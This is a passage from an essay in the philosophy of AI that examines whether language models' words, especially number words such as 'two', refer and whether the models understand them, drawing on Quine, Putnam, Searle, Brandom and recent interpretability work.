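These arguments all try to connect a model's words with things. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued instead that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. Someone who knows that an elm is a tree and that trees have leaves knows part of what "elm" means, even without having seen one. On this theory, the meaning of a model's words depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill concluded that nobody can determine whether a model's words have meaning just from its design, its training text or the fact that it predicts tokens.

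An important part of this role is inferential role, the pattern of inferences a word takes part in. Language models have no obvious problem learning it from text, since connections between words are, as Mandelkern and Linzen put it, their "stock in trade".

But words with the same inferential role can refer to different things. People on Earth and Twin Earth made the same inferences with "water", although the word referred to a different liquid on each planet. Also, not every set of inference rules gives a word a meaning. In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which lets one infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Anyone who adopted it could start from "snow is white" and infer "the moon is made of cheese". Defenders of inferential role therefore usually add a condition, such as that a new word must not allow new inferences between statements that don't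 contain it.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) return to the link with the world, but look for it in the vectors inside a model. They argue that the problem is about referential grounding, the only kind that directly connects a representation with things in the world. They distinguish it from other things people call grounding, which link a representation to sensory or motor representations, other words, a body of knowledge or the way other speakers talk. They also argue that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

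Their positive proposal draws on theories that explain content partly by history. On one such theory, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it has that function because tracking that thing led to success in the past. This could explain why the frog's state is about flies and not bees, if only flies fed its ancestors. For a language model, fine-tuning on human feedback could do what evolution did for the frog. Suppose some vector helps a model to answer questions about Paris. People reward the correct answers, and facts about Paris make those answers correct, so the vector stays in the network partly because of those facts.

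Lederman and Mahowald object that models without human feedback also produce apparently meaningful text. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière do allow that some models could achieve referential grounding in limited domains without human feedback. The paper raises the question of what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Such grounding would at least allow a model's statements to be false about something, not just unlike what people usually write. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

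### Rabbits, cats and cherries

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that even direct contact does not settle what a word refers to. In his example, a linguist is visiting people whose language nobody has translated when a rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The word might refer to rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits, or brief stages of a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at one of its stages. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one doesn't help either, because the linguist needs to know which of their words means "same", and a translator who prefers rabbit parts can translate that word as "belongs with".

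Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that translators have to look at how speakers combine words. If "gavagai" referred to rabbit parts, people should be willing to say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with a white foot. If they say it only of rabbits that are white all over, the word probably refers to rabbits. A translator can keep the rabbit-parts reading by adjusting the meaning of "white" too, but each adjustment makes the translation more contrived.

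Putnam developed a more general argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which shows that the truth of every sentence in a language leaves its references open. Suppose the world contains only two cats, Tom and Felix, and three cherries, and only Tom is asleep. Now swap Tom with cherry 1 and Felix with cherry 2, and reinterpret each word to match:

| Word | Usual reference | After the swap |
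|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | cherry 1 |
| "cat" | Tom, Felix | cherry 1, cherry 2 |
| "cherry" | cherries 1, 2 and 3 | Tom, Felix, cherry 3 |
| "asleep" | Tom | cherry 1 |

"Tom is a cat" is still true, because cherry 1 is among the things that "cat" now applies to. "Felix is asleep" is still false. In general, if h(x) is the thing that replaces x, then a name that used to refer to a now refers to h(a), and a predicate applies to h(x) exactly when it used to apply to x. Every sentence keeps its truth value, and every valid inference stays valid. If reference depended only on which sentences are true and which inferences people make, nothing would determine whether "cat" refers to cats or to cherries.

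The natural reply is that cats, not cherries, caused people to use the word "cat". Putnam answered that "cause" is just another word that one can reinterpret. David Lewis and others objected that causation itself connects the word to cats, whatever anybody means by "causation". This seems right, just as a rope holds a boat to the pier even if the sailors disagree about what "rope" means. Lewis also thought that cats are a more natural group than the jumbled ones a swap can produce, an idea he also applied to plus and quus.

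Piantadosi and Hill can largely accept Putnam's result, since they didn't claim that role fixes reference. But the result rules out the stronger claim that a model could learn what "cat" refers to from the connections between words alone. To learn that, the model needs a causal history like the one Mandelkern and Linzen describe. Quine's and Putnam's arguments apply equally to people, as Quine emphasised, so they don't support the view that people's words refer and a model's don't. Quine's argument even counts against Harnad and the octopus argument, because a visit to the island would not settle whether "coconut" refers to coconuts or to undetached coconut parts.

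### Whether number words are a special case

Nobody has touched the number two, and it doesn't cause anything, so no chain of speakers could lead back to it the way Luke's "Peano" leads back to Peano. If reference required contact with the thing, people's number words would fail to refer, just as a model's would.

In "two is even", the word "two" works like a name. Its inferential role fixes a place in a series, after one and before three, and if Benacerraf was right, there is nothing more to fix. Swapping the numbers 2 and 3 throughout arithmetic, as Putnam swapped cats and cherries, only puts 3 in the place after one.

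In "two cats", the word "two" tells how many cats there are, and Putnam's argument does not affect this. After the swap, "cat" applies to two cherries instead of two cats, but there are still exactly two of them, because a one-to-one swap never changes how many things a word applies to. "Exactly two" therefore keeps its meaning under any such swap, though the reference of "cat" may depend on a history that extends beyond the text.

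The logical formula for "exactly two" shows why. It contains only a variable for what is being counted and words such as "and", "every" and "same", which don't stand for particular objects. Its rules also meet the condition that "tonk" breaks, because they permit no new conclusions about cups. They let someone infer "There are exactly two cups" from "This is a cup, that is a different cup, and there are no others", and vice versa. A learner could acquire these rules from text without encountering a cup.

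Quine's argument still applies to some extent. If "same" meant "part of the same rabbit", two rabbits with thousands of parts between them would count as exactly two gavagai. So "two" is only as determinate as the logical words that define it. But contact with rabbits wouldn't settle the meaning of "same" any more than text does, and a learner couldn't find out what "every" means by touching something.

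Counting seems to be evidence against this conclusion, because it connects number words with actual collections. A system could know many sums without knowing that numbers are used to say how many things there are. The network that adds modulo 113 is an example, since its sums describe positions on a 113-hour clock as well as they describe anything else. A two-knower who can recite the number words up to ten also can't connect most of them with collections. Inferential role is enough only if it includes the step from "this one, that one and no others" to "two", as well as relations between number words.

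A language model's training text is full of such steps, in phrases like "both of them" or "one on each side". More surprisingly, text also supplies things to count. The octopus has no coconuts, but it has the signals on the cable. If one islander promises to send three clicks when dinner is ready, and then sends them, the octopus has encountered exactly three things along with the word for their number. Similarly, a language model's input contains lists of items and questions about how many there are.

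Models don't always count letters well, as DeepSeek-V3's trouble with the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" shows. The letters of a word may not appear as separate tokens, but when DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, it produced the letters it had to count. Its answer described letters in its own text, whereas a model that writes about coconuts has to rely on people who have seen them.

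## Whether models understand

A display at a railway station can show that two trains are late, though it understands nothing about trains or numbers. Its words are meaningful because its designers arranged for them to appear when two trains are late. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a chatbot's sentences are meaningful too, even though nobody plans them in this way. They call meaning "a low bar" and set aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by what it produces.

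So a model's sentences could be meaningful, and even true, without the model understanding any of them. Philosophers have proposed several further conditions for understanding, although Leighton (2026) complains in *Do LLMs Speak?* that the debate conflates different dimensions of meaning and agency. For the argument about exactness, it matters how much each condition excludes. A condition that rules out understanding "bat" and "heap" as well as "two" may be correct, but it doesn't support premise 3.

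### Intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's output clears even the low bar. In their main example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is, so they assume she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners understood it differently. They argue that when a language model produces the same sentence, nothing determines which meaning "bat" has.

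"Two" is much less ambiguous than "bat", but they extend the argument to every word. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to be using a particular set of conventions. They apply this even to "and". Suppose a model always follows the logical rules for "and", inferring "A and B" from A together with B, and either one from "A and B". An AND gate follows the same pattern with voltages. They conclude that the model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the strings it joins are true or false, and they deny that a model's strings are either. The same reasoning would apply to the logical definition of "exactly two". Their argument implies that every word a model produces is meaningless, whether or not its ordinary meaning is exact.

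The intentions they have in mind need not be deliberate. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. Her implicit intention consists in the fact that a thought containing the first concept led her to speak. They give several reasons why a model has nothing comparable. It encodes "bat" as the same vector in both senses. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words. Training also teaches the model only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about which tokens go together.

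The point about the vector holds only where the token enters the network. Attention then mixes in information from the surrounding words, so in later layers "bat" has a different vector after "cave" than after "baseball". In 2019, Emily Reif and colleagues found that an ambiguous word's vectors in the model BERT form separate clusters for its senses. Researchers could swap these vectors to test whether the one for the animal leads a model to write about wings. If it does, that looks much like an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a set of vectors has infinitely many interpretations, but if Quine and Putnam were right, the activity of neurons does too. They would then need a further reason to treat Sita's concepts differently.

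Another thought experiment involves a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but a wildly different interpretation. A model trained on its texts would plausibly have the same parameters and output as one trained on English, so proponents of the argument conclude that models respond only to statistical stand-ins for meaning. But people on Twin Earth also have the same beliefs about "water" as people on Earth, and their word still means something. The thought experiment is also harder to construct for "two", because swapping the objects that words refer to leaves "exactly two" unchanged. Speakers of English\* would therefore have to mean something different by "every" and "same" as well.

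Stone and Stojnić instead question whether meaning depends so closely on intentions. In one of their examples, a doctor wants a patient to have her medication at 6 p.m. He looks at his watch, which shows 4 p.m., points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, so it is actually 5 p.m., and the patient has swapped rooms with someone else. The nurse waits until 7 p.m. and treats the wrong person, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. "In two hours" meant 7 p.m., although the doctor had 6 p.m. in mind.

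The example shows that words can mean something the speaker did not intend. But the doctor did intend to speak English, so the example doesn't show that words can have meaning without any intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that a speaker's intentions are necessary but not sufficient for meaning.

### Crediting models with beliefs

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems such as ChatGPT have the required intentions, as well as beliefs, desires and understanding, all in the full sense. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of the mind or the details of the network. Someone who answers a question normally knows the answer and therefore believes it, and an action normally has an intention behind it. If these connections hold for machines, a model that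 answers that one plus one is two also believes it.

The first step is the easiest to doubt, because "answers" may be a figure of speech. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "knows" she is a computer scientist, but he regards this as loose talk. The literal alternative, that its weights dispose it to produce one string after another, is cumbersome.

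In a dialogue in Cappelen and Dever's earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a character named Alfred doesn't care whether a driver knows that there is a pedestrian in the road, as long as the driver changes course when a detector beeps. The philosopher replies that one could treat all other people the same way, as "lumbering obstacles" without beliefs or plans. Talk of what a system thinks would then be as dispensable for people as for machines. This is a good reply to someone who finds such talk merely unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the talk is true of machines. People might have beliefs that explain their behaviour while machines behave similarly for other reasons.

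Interpretationists see no such gap, because they hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald add that even someone who gives interpretationism only some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the question as largely empirical, because beliefs might help a system predict tokens. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) divides it into two questions, whether models represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. The evidence for representation is stronger for "two" than for most words, because researchers have found vectors for numbers in a model and changed its sums by replacing them. Robust dispositions are a harder condition for a base model to meet, because whether it answers correctly depends on the text it is continuing. Later training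 makes correct answers much more likely.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a supply of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back, based only on their shapes. His answers look like those of a native speaker, but Searle said he still wouldn't understand a word. Since a computer running a program does the same thing, he concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their form, and syntax doesn't supply semantics, or meaning.

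Searle was writing about programs that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger is burnt, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it. Programmers wrote its knowledge of restaurants by hand, and it didn't learn probabilities from data.

In an updated version of the Chinese room, Searle would work through a language model's calculations by hand. Even a small model with a billion parameters needs about two billion additions and multiplications per token, so at one a second he would take more than 60 years to produce a single token. He could roll dice to sample from the probabilities, but he would understand no more Chinese if he always chose the token with the highest score instead. The argument therefore doesn't depend on probability. It implies that anything that merely runs a program understands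 no words at all, including a calculator that always gets its sums right.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle himself doesn't need to understand it, just as a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't need to. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

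Defenders of the reply say that Searle's head might then contain two minds, much as one computer can run two programs with different abilities. If asked about his childhood in English, he would describe his own, but if asked in Chinese, he would pass on whatever answer the rules produced, perhaps about a childhood in Shanghai, without knowing what it meant. Whether Searle understands Chinese is therefore a poor guide to whether the system does. This exposes a gap in his argument, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

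Searle didn't think the objection applied to brains, because he regarded understanding as a product of biology, like photosynthesis. But he didn't identify which properties of the brain produce it, so his theory gives no way to check whether another kind of machine has them.

Searle would have the best chance of learning number words in the Chinese room. He might notice that one character keeps turning up with pairs of things in a list, and that the Chinese characters for one, two and three have one, two and three strokes. If he worked this out, he would understand "two" without leaving the room. His argument shows at most that following the rules doesn't guarantee understanding, not that nobody can gain understanding from symbols alone.

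Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes a statistical encoding from a state that the system uses according to what it is about. A statistical encoding, such as a vector in a network, compresses patterns in data. The other kind of state can be wrong by the system's own standards, not just in an observer's judgment. Wu says an encoding remains merely statistical, however complex it becomes, if the system responds only to its place in a distribution.

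Wu doesn't claim to know that language models lack the richer kind of state, and argues that current philosophy can't explain how any physical system first acquires one. For numbers, there is evidence of more than mere distribution. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped an entry in Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit table, the model's answer changed to match. It is less clear that the model could be wrong by its own standards. A model that checks a sum, finds a mistake and changes its answer comes closer to this than one that produces a single token. Wu's distinction applies to all concepts, not just exact ones.

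### Being answerable for a claim

Inferentialists look for what is missing in the machine's relations with other speakers rather than inside the machine. Robert Brandom, the best known of them, holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment. Someone who says that there are exactly two eggs in a carton is committed to there being more than one and can't consistently add that there are three. Others can ask for reasons, and the speaker would be entitled to the claim if they had looked in the carton. Brandom and others call this practice the space of reasons. A parrot that reliably squawks "two" at every pair of eggs still doesn't take part in it.

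In *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, Sambrotta (2026) supports an article that uses this theory to deny that language models understand. He accepts that their output may be indistinguishable from a competent speaker's, but says they only conform to patterns in text and don't follow rules. Adults who correct a child treat the child as answerable for what it said. Feedback during fine-tuning also corrects a model, but in his view it only teaches the model which words tend to follow others. He calls chatbot claims "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions but aren't made by anyone capable of the commitment an assertion involves.

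Sambrotta's account of training fits the first stage better than the later ones, where a checker can reward correct sums rather than whatever people usually write. He could reply that the model still isn't answerable to the checker, which is a stronger point than the one about statistics.

Sambrotta also rejects the idea that a chatbot makes assertions on someone else's behalf, because usually no particular person or company clearly stands behind them. But sometimes one does, as in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information about refunds that its website's chatbot had given a passenger. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case counts against Sambrotta on this point, but it supports his main claim, since it was the airline that had to pay.

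*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) finds Brandom's ideas useful for understanding the models, but also finds that his sharply separated propositions don't fit well with a network's continuous processing. This point is close to premise 3, but the small network that adds modulo 113 gets exact sums from continuous processing.

One could try to test whether a chatbot stands by its claims. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) treated a chatbot's initial position as a set of commitments, then pushed the chatbot towards morally loaded vocabulary and asked it to accept a finding that clashed with one of its optimistic premises. The chatbot stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it didn't clearly retract what it had claimed. This was a small test of one system, and many people also have trouble retracting their claims.

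Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no test of behaviour could settle whether models understand. He treats being committed to a claim not as an ability but as a position within a practice, where other people can challenge and sanction the speaker, and the speaker bears the consequences of losing their trust. He argues that more capable models don't change this, but leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

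If other people grant the position, however, it is a poor measure of what someone understands. Many courts once refused to let enslaved people testify, although those people understood what they were saying. Fenoglio could answer that enslaved people held one another to account outside the courts. But they could do so because they had the necessary abilities, which suggests that abilities matter after all.

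In *Beyond Observable Performance*, Tinto starts from Kripke's communal view of meaning and proposes that a system can't have real semantic competence unless others can sanction it. Chatbots already meet this condition if a sanction only requires that people can judge a use of a word wrong and correct it. If the speaker must also suffer for the mistake, then an absolute ruler whom nobody dares to punish might not count as understanding the word "two".

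Under these conditions, a model fails to understand the vague word "heap" for the same reason it fails to understand the exact word "two". If anything, number words should be the easiest for a model to master, because people rarely disagree about what follows from "There are exactly two."

### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, required more than answerability to other speakers. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which involves a commitment to getting the world right and taking responsibility for what one does.

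Someone who sees an egg next to its reflection in the shiny wall of a fridge might count two eggs. They will correct themselves when they notice the wall, because they wanted to know how many eggs there were, not how the scene looked. In Smith's view, this difference between appearance and reality doesn't matter to a system that only reckons. The system might add one and one perfectly, but people would have to connect the result with eggs. Smith can therefore accept that a machine calculates with "two" and still deny that it understands what any of its words are about.

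Smith's complaint is almost the opposite of the argument from exactness. He thought early AI research wrongly assumed that the world comes neatly divided into objects for logic to describe, and he credited machine learning with capturing messy detail that logic leaves out. He didn't think more precision would supply what was missing.

A bored cashier may not care whether the till is right, but she still understands "two". Smith could reply that her life as a whole depends on telling real things from apparent ones, even if this sum doesn't matter to her. Having such a stake is a plausible condition for good judgment, but it seems a lot to require for grasping a simple concept.

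### Grades of understanding inside a network

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz judge understanding by what happens inside the network. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they describe understanding as seeing connections and distinguish three grades:

- Conceptual understanding: the network has an internal feature that connects the different ways in which a thing can appear.
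- Understanding the state of the world: the network connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding: the network no longer relies on a collection of separate facts, because it has a mechanism that produces them.

A network would have the first grade of understanding of "two" if the same feature became active for "two", "2", "deux" and "a pair". Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. A model would need the second grade to work out that two eggs remain after someone eats one of three. The network that went from memorising sums to adding on circles is a clear case of the third.

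That network also shows that the third grade can occur without the others. It adds perfectly, but it never received numbers as words or as counts of anything. A mechanical adding machine also has a mechanism that works for every sum up to its limit, and few people would say it understands numbers. The third grade is much better evidence of understanding when a system has the first two as well.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that larger models often use several mechanisms side by side, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it combines a last-digit table with an estimate. They don't claim that models understand things the way people do.

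*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) suggests that if models think at all, they probably think only by association, as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. The last-digit table fits this description, since 6 and 9 simply lead to 5. Adding on circles doesn't fit, because it gives the right answer even for pairs of numbers that weren't in the training data.

Searle would reply that looking inside a network reveals only more symbol handling. But teachers distinguish between a pupil who has memorised the times tables and one who knows why they work, and they judge by what each pupil can work out and how, not by biology. If that is evidence of understanding in people, it should be some evidence of it in machines, even if it isn't sufficient.

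Unlike the conditions that concern intentions, symbols and norms, this approach can give different answers for different concepts. A model might not count as understanding "two", for example, if its number vectors tracked only rough size. The number vectors in GPT-J and the other models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied track more than rough size.

### Human-level performance

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". To meet it, a system must perform well across a broad range of areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, but it doesn't need to be built like a brain. A calculator is too narrow to qualify, however well it adds. A model's success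 with "two" is therefore only a small part of the evidence for its general intelligence.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) replied that the definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". He also argued that it is too broad, because an imitation could meet it, just as fool's gold fits the description "yellowish metal". He holds that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, skill in mathematics and language normally results from intelligence but is not the same as intelligence.

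Feser compares AI to stage magic. Even if real magic existed, conjurors such as Penn and Teller would not be doing it, because sleight of hand can only produce an illusion. Likewise, he says, developers design AI to imitate intelligence with methods that require none. Borrowing Searle's terms, he argues that machine learning, like older programs, responds to the physical form of a word such as "love" and not to its meaning. In his view, the imitation works because form and meaning usually go together, and more data only makes it more convincing.

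His complaint about the definition is fair, since good performance doesn't by itself show what produces it. The comparison with magic is less convincing. A conjuror knows how the trick works before performing it, whereas Anthropic's researchers had to investigate their own model to find out how it adds, because they had designed its training procedure but not its method of adding. Gomes and Shyam (2024) and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) both deny that next-token prediction rules out cognition, though Gomes and Shyam add that this doesn't imply that current models have it.

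Neurons also respond to the physical properties of the signals they receive, so the argument would imply that brains, like machines, understand nothing at all, "two" included. Feser, who follows Ross, would accept that a brain by itself understands nothing.

Feser also says that Chen and colleagues rely on a version of Turing's test, which can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that Turing never meant it to. In his reading, Turing replaced the question of whether a machine is intelligent with the question of whether people will consider it intelligent.

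People can be more or less demanding when they judge whether a system understands. Rapaport borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Turing compared his test to an oral examination, which shows whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". To test whether a system understands "two", a friendly examiner might ask for one plus one. An aggressive examiner might ask how many heaps there are after someone pushes two together, or whether an egg and its reflection make two eggs.

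Good answers to such questions are the main evidence a teacher has that a pupil understands. Feser objects to how a machine produces its answers, so he could accept that it would answer all these questions correctly and still call the result an imitation. Examining a machine's answers therefore cannot refute his position, and finding mistakes in them does not support it.
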